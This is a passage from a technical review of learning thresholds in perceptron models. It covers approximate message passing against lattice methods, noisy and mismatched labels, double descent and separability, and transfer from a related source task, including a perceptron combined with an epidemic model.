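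LLL may return coefficients as large as about 2^(d/2), so there are roughly 2^(d²/2) combinations to rule out. The outputs must therefore be accurate to the order of d² binary digits, or about half a million for 1,000 weights, so even very small measurement errors defeat the method.

The advantage can be much larger with binary weights. When the output is the weighted sum itself, without noise, solving state evolution shows that AMP needs about 0.48 outputs per weight. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction and Integer Relation Detection* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) proves that a lattice method needs only one output. One exact real number can encode all d bits of the teacher, and LLL can extract them.

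Benedetti and colleagues mention a similar exception to the argument from stability. In XOR-SAT, a logic puzzle made of equations between bits, the solutions have the same kind of gap, yet Gaussian elimination always solves it quickly. Both exceptions rely on exact equations. A label of the sign perceptron provides only an inequality, so the lattice method does not apply there and does not change the range from 1.249 to 1.493. But it does refute the general claim that no efficient algorithm can succeed where AMP fails, at least without noise.

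A small amount of noise in the labels can reverse the conclusion. Song, Zadik and Bruna also proved that an efficient algorithm for learning periodic rules from these noisy labels would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. Cryptographers believe that no such quantum algorithm exists.

### How strong noise widens the gap

For symmetric rules, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* calculates how quickly the gap grows as the labels become noisier. Each label is

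y = √λ σ(z) + ξ,

where σ is a symmetric function, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise sensitivity exponent β\* is the smallest whole number β for which

E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)] ≠ 0.

As λ goes to zero, AMP beats guessing only when α is at least of order λ^(−β\*). A learner with unlimited computing time needs α only of order 1/λ, whatever the value of β\*. If β\* is 2, dividing λ by ten multiplies the α that AMP needs by a hundred and the α that the unlimited learner needs by ten.

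The exponent follows from the stability condition α_c = 1/E[A(y)²], where A(y) measures how far the mean square of z among inputs with label y differs from 1. When λ is small, one can expand A(y) in powers of √λ. The k-th term is proportional to λ^(k/2) E[σ(z)^k (z² − 1)], so the first term that does not vanish is the one with k = β\*. Squaring it gives

α_c ≈ β\*! / (c² λ^(β\*)), with c = E[σ(z)^(β\*) (z² − 1)].

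An exponent of 1 means that the average label changes with z², so a student can detect the teacher's direction from the labels themselves. This holds for |z|, z² and the symmetric door. With the cut-off K = 0.6745, the door has c = 0.857, so AMP's threshold under strong noise is about 1.36/λ. If the exponent is 2, as it is for z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the student can't detect the direction from the average label in this way and has to use the squares of the labels, in which the signal is much weaker relative to the noise. Every polynomial of degree below 20 has an exponent of at most 2. Functions with larger finite exponents exist, but they are usually fine-tuned.

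An unlimited learner avoids this penalty because it does not have to start near zero overlap. To leading order, the contribution of the labels to the free entropy is proportional to

αλ Σ c_k² q^k / k!,

where c_k is the correlation of σ with the k-th Hermite polynomial. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, only the term with q⁴ remains. At q = 0.1 it is 10,000 times smaller than at q = 1, so the labels give AMP almost no push away from zero. At large overlaps, however, the contribution is of order αλ, and a student close to the teacher becomes the most probable once αλ passes a fixed value.

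The same effect can occur without noise in the labels. One example is a network that sums the outputs of p hidden units, each with its own weights and the same symmetric function σ. For any one unit, the combined output of the others acts like noise, with λ = 1/p. When p is large, AMP needs on the order of p^(β\*) examples per input to detect the individual units, while replica calculations indicate that a learner with unlimited computation needs only about p.

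## Noisy labels, mismatched students and loss minimisation

Most of the thresholds so far assume clean labels and a student that knows how the teacher produced them. Without these assumptions, some jumps disappear and others move to larger sample ratios. Training by loss minimisation also adds transitions that a Bayes-optimal learner does not have.

No student can predict random errors in new labels. In this section, "error" therefore means disagreement with the teacher's uncorrupted label.

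### Labels flipped at random

Suppose a binary teacher uses the sign rule, but each label is flipped with probability f. If f is below one half, a student can still identify the teacher exactly at a finite α, without knowing f, by choosing the weights with the fewest training errors.

The survivor count extends to this case. A wrong student with error ε fits the labels as well as the teacher only if chance has flipped at least half of the labels on which the two disagree. Over n examples, the probability of this is at most

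[1 − ε(1 − 2√(f(1 − f)))]^n.

Replacing (1 − ε)^n with this expression gives an upper bound on the threshold. Counting bits gives a lower bound, because a label with flip probability f carries at most 1 − H(f) bits, where H is the binary entropy in bits. The replica formula gives the threshold itself, and the proof by Barbier and colleagues covers this kind of noise.

| Labels flipped | Lower bound from bits | Replica threshold α_IT | Upper bound from counting |
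|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.8 | 2.75 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 5.30 | 7.3 | 12.4 |

The Bayes-optimal error still jumps when some labels are flipped. With 10% flipped, it drops from about 17% to zero at α ≈ 2.5, although approximate message passing needs more data. As the fraction f of flipped labels approaches one half, the threshold grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f)².

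As with clean labels, there are no other students close to the teacher, because the evidence against a wrong student is proportional to its error ε, while the entropy falls faster as ε approaches zero, roughly as ε² ln(1/ε).

### Noise near the decision boundary

The outcome is different if the noise enters before the sign is taken, so that y = sign(z + ση), where z is the teacher's weighted sum and η is standard Gaussian noise. Labels far from the boundary are then almost always right, and labels close to it are nearly random. But only inputs close to the boundary can distinguish the teacher from a very similar student. The evidence against such a student is now only of order ε², which is smaller than the entropy when ε is small enough, so some slightly wrong students remain plausible at any fixed α.

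More generally, suppose the probability of a +1 label differs from 1/2 by an amount that scales as |z|^δ near the boundary. The evidence is then of order ε^(1+2δ) if δ < 1/2 and of order ε² if δ > 1/2, so exact identification at a finite α requires δ < 1/2. Random flips have δ = 0 and Gaussian noise has δ = 1.

A Bayes-optimal learner still approaches a binary teacher quickly. With σ = 1, the noise corrupts 25% of labels. According to the replica equations, about 1.5% of the learner's weights have the wrong sign at α = 10 and 0.1% at α = 20. The fraction keeps falling exponentially but does not reach zero.

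Gaussian noise of this kind also arises when the student has fewer inputs than the teacher. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre used one step of replica symmetry breaking to calculate the effect for binary students trained to make as few errors as possible.

| Teacher's inputs missing | Lowest possible error | α at which the error jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.24 |
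| 0.02% | 0.5% | 1.25 |
| 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.29 |
| 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.64 |
| 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.83 |

The jump now leads to a student close to the best possible one instead of to the best one itself. The student then improves gradually, and its excess error falls as ((ln α)/α)². When slightly more than 1% of the inputs are missing, the poor and good groups of students merge and the jump disappears. Noise in the training makes the jump more robust, and in the high-temperature limit it persists until about 7% of the inputs are missing.

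The type of noise matters more than the amount. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels delays the jump, while losing 1% of the inputs nearly removes it, even though this corrupts only about 3% of the labels.

Sporre's student also learns more slowly than a Bayes-optimal one, whose error falls exponentially. Counting errors treats every mistake alike, although a mistake close to the boundary is weak evidence against a student. A student can correct for this if it knows the noise level. Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, studied students that assume a particular noise level and found that assuming the teacher's true level is close to the best choice, even for a Gibbs learner. They also found that the effect of noise is often a simple rescaling of α.

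### The linear perceptron and the peak at α = 1

A linear perceptron outputs the weighted sum itself and is usually trained by minimising the squared error on the examples. With clean outputs, each example gives one linear equation for the d weights. The generalisation error falls steadily to zero at α = 1, where there are as many equations as unknowns.

Training is very slow near α = 1. Krogh and Hertz (1990) solved the dynamics and found a relaxation time proportional to 1/(1 − √α)². Gradient descent corrects the weights along each direction at a speed set by how much the inputs vary along it, and the slowest of these speeds is proportional to (1 − √α)². Training at α = 1.1 therefore takes about 70 times as long as at α = 2. Exactly at α = 1, the speeds extend down to zero, and the network approaches perfect generalisation as a power law in time, t^(−1/2), instead of exponentially.

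With noise in the outputs, the same slow directions cause a peak in the error. The inputs hardly vary along them, so fitting the noise requires very large changes in the weights. Let the noise have variance σ², and let the student take the shortest weight vector that fits when there are several. For teacher weights with mean square 1, standard least-squares theory gives a mean squared error of

1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1.

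| α | Squared error, clean outputs | Squared error, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 |

A student with all its weights at zero would have an error of 1, so between α = 0.9 and α = 1.1 the trained student does worse than one with zero weights. Krogh and Hertz's abstract gives the same divergence just above the threshold, as 1/(√α − 1).

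This peak is the simplest form of double descent, which is usually described with a fixed number of examples and a growing number of features. The error falls, then rises to a peak where the model can just fit the data, and then falls again. Viering and Loog point out that double descent is closely related to learning curves in which performance gets worse with more data.

Regularisation can remove the peak without changing the data. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, adding the penalty σ²|w|² to the squared error makes the minimiser the Bayes-optimal estimate. A Bayes-optimal learner could always ignore extra examples, so they cannot raise its expected error, and its learning curve has no peak.

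Even with noiseless labels, the threshold at α = 1 depends on what information about the weights the student uses. It is the information-theoretic limit for Gaussian weights. For binary weights, the lattice method described earlier needs only one exact output, but least squares still needs d because it doesn't use the constraint that the weights are binary.

### When the data stop being separable

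Logistic regression has a similar transition. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, doubling its length makes every answer more confident and lowers the loss, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Logistic regression has a finite solution only when no weight vector separates the two classes.

A weight vector w gives each of the n examples a margin, y_μ w·x_μ, which is positive if w classifies the example correctly. As w varies, the possible lists of n margins form a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. The data are separable if this subspace contains a point whose coordinates are all positive. For random labels, the subspace is random, and it contains such a point with high probability when d > n/2. The threshold is therefore α = 2, as Thomas Cover showed.

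Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that the transition stays sharp when the labels depend on the inputs through a logistic model. For a model with balanced classes, the threshold α_sep satisfies

1/α_sep = min over t of E[max(tV − G, 0)²],

where V is the label times the teacher's weighted sum, scaled to variance 1, and G is independent standard Gaussian noise. If the labels are random, the minimum is 1/2, at t = 0. The more the labels depend on the inputs, the larger α_sep becomes, and without noise the data remain separable at every α.

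Their simulations with 4,000 examples agree closely with the theory. When 90% of the labels are +1 and the inputs carry no information about them, the predicted threshold is 3.92 examples per weight. In 50 trials at each setting, a finite solution always existed above about 4.2 and never below about 3.6.

*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2019) describes gradient descent on both sides of the transition. When a finite solution exists, gradient descent has the same classification error as that solution. When the data are separable, the weights grow without limit, but the error matches that of the perceptron with the largest margin, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. The test error shows double descent.

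The position of the peak depends on the loss. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) compares two losses on the same kind of data. With squared error, the peak occurs where the number of features equals the number of examples, and with logistic loss it occurs where the data become linearly separable. The amount of information in the data does not depend on the loss, so it cannot alone determine where the peak occurs.

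### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) treats some of the noisy labels as worth remembering. A teacher with Gaussian weights labels most of the examples, and the remaining fraction φ, the facts, have random labels. The student should generalise the teacher's rule and also reproduce the facts. It does not know which examples are facts, so during learning the facts act as label flips with probability φ/2.

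In their analysis, a single-layer student that minimises the squared error with almost no penalty on the weights reproduces every label up to α = 1, whatever the share of facts. With the hinge loss, which penalises an example only if its margin is below 1, the student can reproduce every label as long as the data are separable. Their equation for the limit of separability agrees with Candès and Sur's formula applied to random flips.

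| Share of facts | Equivalent flip rate | α up to which the data are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 25% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.8 |
| 2% | 1% | 6.7 |

The Bayes-optimal learner has no transition at any of these values. Farné and colleagues state that its two equations have a single solution for every α and every share of facts, so its error falls smoothly. With 20% facts, the data stop being separable at α = 3.0. This changes what a margin-based method can fit but causes no abrupt change in the best achievable learning curve.

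No penalty strength makes a single-layer student good at both following the rule and storing the facts. A student identical to the teacher would get half of the facts wrong, because the facts' labels have nothing to do with the rule. Methods that add many non-linear features can store the facts in those features and still follow the rule.

When data are scarce, a well-chosen penalty brings simple losses close to the optimum for learning the rule alone. With 10% facts and α ≈ 2.2, the Bayes-optimal error is 20.1%, and the best single-layer students reach 20.8% with squared error and 20.9% with the hinge loss. The gap widens as data accumulate. With 20% facts, the formulas for large α give errors of about 0.92/α for the Bayes-optimal learner and 0.38/√α with squared error, or 0.9% and 3.8% at α = 100. Farné and colleagues conjecture that the error with the hinge loss also falls as 1/√α whenever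 there are any facts.

Both of these losses are convex, but a non-convex loss can produce a jump even with continuous weights. Luo and Wong (2001), in *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons*, studied perceptrons with a smooth S-shaped output, trained by squared error on noisy examples. Such a student can either fit a badly corrupted example well or fit it poorly and the others better, and there may be no stable solution in between. Their theory predicts a transition from poor to good generalisation, and their simulations confirm it.

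### Correlated and non-Gaussian inputs

Correlations between inputs affect some thresholds but not others. Candès and Sur's separability threshold does not depend on the covariance of the inputs, as long as the variance of the teacher's weighted sum stays the same. This is because an invertible linear change of coordinates turns correlated Gaussian inputs into independent ones, and classes that a plane can separate in one set of coordinates can also be separated by a plane in the other.

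This argument fails for binary weights, because the weights are no longer +1 or −1 after the change of coordinates. In *Learning of correlated patterns by simple perceptrons*, Shinzato and Kabashima (2008) used the replica method to compare independent inputs with inputs made as close to orthogonal as possible. The threshold for identifying a binary teacher falls from 1.245 with independent inputs to 1.101 with near-orthogonal ones.

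Orthogonal inputs help because each label is hard to predict from the earlier ones. Shinzato and Kabashima find that every label supplies a full bit for continuous weights and α up to 1. For binary weights, the new threshold corresponds to an average of 0.91 bits per label, compared with 0.80 for independent inputs. They conjecture that no other arrangement of inputs of the same total strength does better. The advantage is confined to small samples, since the error for continuous weights at large α is still 0.625/α to leading order.

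The theory is also less dependent on Gaussian inputs than it may appear. The proof by Barbier and colleagues already covers non-Gaussian inputs with independent entries. Real data have dependent entries, and there the results concern loss minimisation:

- *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the separability transition to elliptical inputs, such as Gaussian vectors multiplied by random lengths, and to a wide range of models with two possible labels.
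- Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, prove that a mixture of homogeneous Gaussian clouds gives the same minimum training loss as a single Gaussian with the corresponding covariance. They observe the same on many real data sets.
- *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) tests three standard sets of images, passed through random features and labelled by a random teacher. The training loss follows the Gaussian prediction, and so does the separability threshold.

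Random labels and random teachers are favourable cases for the Gaussian prediction, because the labels have no special relation to the structure of the inputs. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) examines when the prediction fails. It separates the claim that the test error matches the Gaussian value from the claim that the student's weighted sum on a new input is Gaussian. With squared error, the test error can match even when the weighted sum is not Gaussian, but the paper also gives examples in which both claims fail. A training loss that agrees with the Gaussian theory therefore does not show that the predicted test error is right.

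### How finite networks round the thresholds

In a finite network, each of these transitions is spread over a range of α. For random labels and inputs in general position, Cover's counting argument gives the exact probability that the data are separable. This probability falls from 97% at α = 1.5 to 8% at α = 2.5 with 20 weights, and from 99.9% at α = 1.9 to 0.1% at α = 2.1 with 2,000 weights. Candès and Sur proved that the width of the transition also shrinks as 1/√n when the labels depend on the inputs.

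The threshold for identifying a binary teacher is harder to measure, because a full search is feasible only for small networks. Shinzato and Kabashima searched all students in networks of 6 to 19 weights, with a million trials for each combination of network size and number of examples. For each size, they estimated the average number of examples per weight needed before only the teacher fits. Extrapolating to infinite size gave 1.245 for independent inputs, which matches the theory, and 1.111 for orthogonalised inputs, where the theory predicts 1.101.

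Finite size can also make a threshold appear where there is none. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, a Bayes-optimal learner gets a non-vanishing fraction of a binary teacher's weights wrong at any fixed α. But once the expected number of wrong weights falls below one, the learner will usually match the teacher exactly in a simulation. This happens at α ≈ 20 for 1,000 weights and at α ≈ 47 for a million. Repeating the simulation at several sizes reveals the difference, since a real threshold settles at a fixed α as the network grows, while this apparent one keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of weights.

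## A related task as prior knowledge: how the thresholds move

A learner often knows something about a task before seeing any examples. Suppose it has already learned a source task, whose teacher has weights v, and must now learn a target task, whose teacher has weights w\*. The similarity ρ of the tasks is the normalised inner product of v and w\*. For binary weights, the two teachers agree on a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of their weights.

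The best case is a Bayes-optimal learner that knows v and ρ exactly. It could always ignore the source, so knowing the source never raises its expected error. Negative transfer can only affect learners that use the source suboptimally.

### Turning the source into a biased prior

With binary weights, a change of coordinates turns the target into an ordinary perceptron problem. Multiply each input component xᵢ by the source weight vᵢ, and each target weight w\*ᵢ by vᵢ as well. Since vᵢ² = 1, every weighted sum stays the same, and so does every label. The new inputs are still independent, with mean zero and variance one. But the new target weights are +1 wherever the two teachers agree and −1 elsewhere, so their prior is

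P₀(+1) = (1 + ρ)/2 and P₀(−1) = (1 − ρ)/2.

The replica formula that Barbier and colleagues proved covers this prior, so it applies here without change. Of its two equations, only the one that depends on the prior is different:

q = E[w₀ tanh(r w₀ + √r G + h)], with h = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The constant h represents the source's evidence about one weight. Without target examples, r is zero and the equation gives q = ρ². Instead of 50%, the Bayes-optimal error therefore starts at arccos(√q)/π = arccos(ρ)/π, which is 33% for ρ = 0.5 and 20% for ρ = 0.8. A learner gets the same error by using the source weights unchanged. A Gibbs student starts at 42% and 28% for the same values of ρ, because it guesses at random which weights differ.

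A negative ρ is just as useful as a positive one of the same size, since the learner can reverse all the source weights.

Approximate message passing (AMP) needs only a small change too. It starts from the estimates ρvᵢ instead of zero, and its last step becomes ŵᵢ = tanh(r bᵢ + h vᵢ), where bᵢ is the reading of weight i. Liu, Rush and Baron (2020), in *Rigorous State Evolution Analysis for Approximate Message Passing with Side Information*, study this kind of update for problems whose outputs are noisy weighted sums. Their algorithm estimates each weight from its noisy reading and a known quantity correlated with that weight. The standard proofs of state evolution do not cover this algorithm, because the known quantity, and therefore the update function, differs from weight to weight. Liu and colleagues prove that state evolution still predicts the error when the inputs are Gaussian and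 the update functions are sufficiently smooth. One proposed use is in wireless communication, where earlier estimates of a radio channel help estimate its current state.

### Bounds on the new threshold

The bounds and thresholds below come from calculations made here, using the counting arguments and the replica formula from earlier sections.

When the target is similar to the source, the learner has fewer bits left to learn. If the two teachers differ on a fraction f = (1 − ρ)/2 of their weights, the target contains H(f) bits per weight that the source does not, where H is the binary entropy. A label supplies at most one bit, so perfect generalisation requires α ≥ H(f). This lower bound is 1 for ρ = 0, 0.811 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.469 for ρ = 0.8.

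For an upper bound, count the wrong students that fit the examples, but only those with the right overlap with the source. At ρ = 0.8, the target differs from the source on 10% of the weights, and so does every student that counts. Suppose a student misses some of the real differences, amounting to a fraction a of all the weights. To keep the right overlap with the source, it must also have a fraction a of false differences. It then has 2a of its weights wrong, and its overlap with the target is R = 1 − 4a. The entropy of these students, in nats per weight, is

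s(R) = 0.1 H₀(a/0.1) + 0.9 H₀(a/0.9), with a = (1 − R)/4,

where H₀ is the binary entropy in nats. The first term counts the ways to choose the missed differences, and the second counts the ways to choose the false ones.

As before, the expected number of surviving students falls below one when α exceeds s(R)/[−ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]. Most students have R = 0.64 and are eliminated by α ≈ 0.99. The last to be eliminated have R ≈ 0.82. Their entropy is 0.247 and each example eliminates 19.4% of them, which gives an upper bound of 0.247/0.216 ≈ 1.15. The same calculation gives 1.36 for ρ = 0.5 and the earlier bound of about 1.45 for ρ = 0.

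### Why the source saves fewer examples than bits

At ρ = 0.8 the source supplies 53% of the bits in the target, but it reduces the number of examples needed by less than 53%. A learner that has the source can already predict most labels, so it gains less information from each one.

Before the first target example, the learner's average uncertainty about a label is −Ψ(ρ²), where Ψ is the output term of the replica formula. This is 0.87 bits for ρ = 0.5 and 0.62 bits for ρ = 0.8. Extra knowledge cannot increase the average uncertainty, so these values are also the most information that any later label can supply on average. Dividing the bits still to be learned by this maximum raises the lower bounds to 0.93 and 0.76, respectively.

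Solving the replica equations with the biased prior gives the thresholds themselves.

| Similarity ρ | Error before any target example | Bits per weight still to learn | Better lower bound | α_IT | Upper bound from counting | α_AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.249 | 1.45 | 1.493 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

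A source with ρ = 0.5 thus reduces the number of target examples needed by about 9%, and one with ρ = 0.8 reduces it by about 28%. With 10,000 weights and ρ = 0.8, the number falls from 12,490 to about 9,000. A weakly related source with ρ = 0.1 makes little difference, since it reduces the bits to be learned by only 0.7%.

Even with a very similar source, learning the target task takes more examples than a simple bit count suggests. At ρ = 0.98, only 1% of the weights differ, and 0.08 bits per weight would identify them. If each label supplied one bit, 0.08 examples per weight would be enough. But the source already predicts about 94% of the labels correctly, so a label supplies at most 0.21 bits on average. The threshold therefore lies between 0.39 and 0.61 examples per weight, at least about five times the simple count.

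The source also does not remove the hard phase. At each similarity in the table, AMP needs about 20% more examples than a learner with unlimited computing time.

The jump remains for every ρ below 1, but it shrinks as ρ increases. Just below α_IT, the Bayes-optimal error is about 19% without a source, 16% with ρ = 0.5 and 12% with ρ = 0.8. As before, the jump occurs because the examples leave an empty region around the teacher.

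### Continuous weights: an early advantage that fades

If both teachers have Gaussian weights, the source gives each target weight its own prior, with mean ρvᵢ and variance 1 − ρ². The equation for q becomes

1 − q = 1/(r + 1/(1 − ρ²)).

Under the sign rule, the learning curve stays smooth, and the source helps mainly at small α. At α = 1, a source with ρ = 0.8 lowers the Bayes-optimal error from about 25% to 16%. At α = 20, the error is about 2.2%, and the source reduces it by less than a hundredth of its value.

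The benefit of the source task fades as α grows because the source contributes a fixed precision, 1/(1 − ρ²), while the precision r from the examples grows as α². For binary weights, however, the same fixed amount of knowledge lowers the number of examples needed for perfect generalisation.

### Symmetric rules lose their chance-level phase

A source task changes early learning most when the rule is symmetric. Symmetric rules have a chance-level phase only if the prior has mean zero, but the biased prior has mean ρ. If ρ is non-zero, the overlap therefore starts at q = ρ², and the learner does better than guessing before it sees any target examples.

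When ρ is small, the advantage is small too. Let α_c be AMP's weak-recovery threshold without a source. For small overlaps, one round of AMP turns q into approximately ρ² + (α/α_c)q. Below α_c, repeated rounds therefore lead to

q ≈ ρ²/(1 − α/α_c).

So the examples amplify the information from the source, and the amplification grows as α approaches α_c. For the symmetric door with K = 0.6745, α_c ≈ 1.36. At α = 1, the examples multiply q by about 3.8, so a source with ρ = 0.1 gives AMP an overlap √q of about 0.19. The source thus removes the chance-level phase, but the plateau remains, with AMP's error at about 49.2%, against 49.8% from the source alone.

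A source also saves time above α_c. With ρ = 0.1, AMP can skip the roughly 50 steps it needed to reach an overlap of 0.1 in the earlier phase-retrieval example.

The later jump to perfect generalisation can remain. For the door with binary weights, it remains at every ρ below 1, because the region around the teacher is still empty.

If the source rule is also symmetric, the learner can recover the source weights only up to an overall sign. This ambiguity does not matter, because w\* and −w\* give the same target labels, so the learner can use either sign.

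### Vanishing side information in definitions and proofs

Theorists use the same effect to define the weak-recovery threshold. In *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) give the learner a noisy copy of the teacher's weights, run AMP until it converges, and only then let the strength of the copy go to zero. The threshold is the smallest α at which the overlap stays positive. This works because, in the formula above, ρ²/(1 − α/α_c) goes to zero with ρ for any α below α_c, while above α_c even an arbitrarily weak clue leads to a finite overlap.

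Troiani and colleagues apply this to a network with two attention layers, which mix the items of a sequence according to how similar they are. Reversing the sign of a layer's weights does not change the output, so the learner again starts with no information about the weights. AMP begins to learn the second layer at α ≈ 0.14 and the first only at α ≈ 0.79. The threshold for the first layer is calculated assuming that AMP has already partly learned the second. They also started AMP with strong side information, and it reached the same overlaps as it did without it. This suggests that AMP is optimal in this model, because in a hard phase a good start would lead to a better solution.

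Proofs of replica formulas use weak side information for a different purpose, to keep the overlap close to its average. Nandy and Sen (2024), in *Bayes optimal learning in high-dimensional linear regression with network side information*, describe this step as critical for interpolation proofs. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* notes that the theorem on optimal errors for rules with several hidden directions also needs side information, for instance to break symmetries.

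The side information vanishes very slowly in some of these proofs. Barbier and colleagues add readings of the weights with a signal-to-noise ratio between ½d^(−1/16) and d^(−1/16). For a million weights, that is between 0.21 and 0.42, which would give a real learner noticeable help. The theorem still holds, since it concerns only the limit of infinite d, but the proof guarantees little about networks of ordinary size.

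### When more source data stop helping

So far the learner has known the source teacher exactly. With binary weights and clean labels, learning the source teacher takes only a finite number of source examples per weight. Once the source's own sample ratio passes 1.249, a learner with unlimited computing time can recover all but a vanishing fraction of v's weights. It can then work out the label of any further source example, so more source data add nothing. The learner only has to learn how the target differs from the source.

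Below the threshold, the learner has only an average ⟨vᵢ⟩ for each source weight, and its best first estimate of the target weight is ρ⟨vᵢ⟩. If the source overlap is q_s, the target overlap therefore starts at ρ²q_s, and the error at arccos(ρ√q_s)/π. For ρ = 0.8, the starting error on the target is

- 34% with 0.6 source examples per weight,
- 30% with 1.0,
- 27% just below 1.249,
- 20% at any higher ratio.

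The phase transition in the source task thus makes the target error drop suddenly, even with no target examples. For a learner that uses AMP on the source, the starting error falls gradually to 23% and drops to 20% only when the source ratio passes 1.493.

Noise delays this saturation. If 10% of the source labels are flipped at random, the learner needs about 2.5 source examples per weight to identify v. If the source weights are Gaussian, there is no saturation point under the sign rule. More source data always brings the starting error closer to arccos(ρ)/π, but by ever smaller amounts.

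### Two noisy data sets that inform each other

Often the learner knows neither hidden vector in advance and must estimate both from noisy data. Keup and Zdeborová (2024), in *Optimal thresholds and algorithms for a model of multi-modal learning*, study this case without labels. They consider two noisy data matrices, each containing a weak pattern that is the product of two hidden vectors. One of the first pattern's hidden vectors has correlation c with one of the second's.

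Suppose the two matrices are equally informative, and scale the signal strength so that AMP can detect a pattern in a single matrix from strength 1. With both matrices, Keup and Zdeborová find that AMP succeeds from

1/(1 + c²).

A correlation of c = 0.8 lowers the required strength to 0.61. At c = 1 the required strength falls to 0.5, because the two matrices then amount to one larger matrix with a single pattern.

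The second matrix lowers the threshold, whereas a known source removes it. Each pattern stays the same when its hidden vector changes sign, so if neither matrix provides any initial information about its vector, the correlation between the vectors doesn't help. But if one pattern is detectable alone, any non-zero correlation makes the other partly detectable, however noisy its matrix is, because the detectable pattern then acts as a known source.

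The second matrix does not change the kind of transition, and Keup and Zdeborová found no transitions beyond those that a single matrix already has. With Gaussian hidden vectors, the overlap still rises continuously from zero. In an example where only 2% of the entries of one hidden vector in each pattern are non-zero, there is still a jump and a hard phase. With c ≈ 0.56, the second matrix raises the noise level that AMP can tolerate from 0.57 to 0.61, but a learner with unlimited computing time could tolerate 0.71.

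Standard methods for linking two data sets gain much less. Canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the combinations of variables that are most correlated between the sets, needed about 3.78 samples per variable in one example, whereas the optimum was about 0.04.

Nandy and Sen study side information in the form of a network between the weights. Each weight is either in or out of a hidden group, and membership affects its likely value. Two weights in the group are connected with a different probability from any other pair. The learner receives the network and noisy weighted sums of random inputs. In the biology applications they have in mind, the inputs are gene activities, and the network records which genes tend to be active together.

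Nandy and Sen's version of AMP uses the network to help estimate the weights, and the estimated weights to help find the group. They prove a formula for the total information in the two kinds of data, with one variable for the quality of each kind of estimate. AMP is optimal if it ends at the minimum of this formula, as it must when there is only one solution. When there is more than one, a hard phase can appear, as in the perceptron.

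### A perceptron combined with an epidemic

Side information can also be about the labels rather than the weights. *Inference in Spreading Processes with Neural-Network Priors* (Ghio, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2025) combines a perceptron with an epidemic on a network. The perceptron, whose weights are unknown, determines from each person's known characteristics whether they are infected at the start. The learner observes the infection times of a randomly chosen fraction s of the people, called sensors, and has to work out who the first cases were.

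In perceptron terms, each person is an example, and the label is whether that person was infected at the start. A sensor reveals its own label, and its infection time also gives evidence about the labels of people nearby. This evidence enters the calculation on the output side, whereas a source teacher enters through the prior on the weights. The sample ratio α is the number of people divided by the number of perceptron weights.

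With Gaussian weights, the accuracy improves smoothly as the share of sensors grows. With binary weights and a large enough α, it jumps to perfect recovery of all the first cases. The two kinds of weights differ in the same way in the perceptron alone.

For comparison, a learner that ignores the epidemic has sα labels per weight, so the fraction of sensors it needs is the perceptron's threshold divided by α. If half of the people are infected at the start, this threshold is 1.249 in principle and 1.493 for AMP. With six people per weight, perfect recovery requires 21% of the people to be sensors in principle, and 25% for AMP.

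Ghio and colleagues map what changes when the learner also uses the epidemic, for cases where 16% or 2% of the people are infected at the start. Their phase diagram has three ranges of α, separated by the two thresholds of the perceptron alone for the same share of first cases:

| People per weight, α | What happens as the share of sensors grows |
|---|---|
| Below the perceptron's α_IT | Perfect recovery is impossible, even if everyone is a sensor |
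| Between its α_IT and α_AMP | Perfect recovery becomes possible, but their algorithm never achieves it |
| Above its α_AMP | Perfect recovery first becomes possible and later achievable, with a hard phase in between |

The boundaries between these ranges do not move, because at s = 1 the learner already has every label and the epidemic adds no information. Above these boundaries, the epidemic lowers both the share of sensors needed in principle and the share the algorithm needs. For large α, the algorithm's share still falls in proportion to 1/α.

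The epidemic helps most when first cases are rare and transmission is nearly certain. If an infected person always infects every neighbour one step later, the time of an infection gives the exact distance to the nearest first case. Random delays make this distance less certain, and the thresholds move back towards those of the perceptron alone.

These thresholds come from simulations, not a proof. Each network had about 2.5 billion pairs of a person and a weight, or roughly 120,000 people and 20,000 weights at six people per weight. Close to the jump, a few runs with binary weights ended in states that violated a consistency condition for optimal inference, and Ghio and colleagues left these runs out of their plots. Such runs became rarer as the networks grew, and Ghio and colleagues conjecture that they disappear in the limit of large networks. They also conjecture that no algorithm within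 broad classes of fast methods does better than theirs, so the hard phase rests on a conjecture here, as it does in the perceptron alone.

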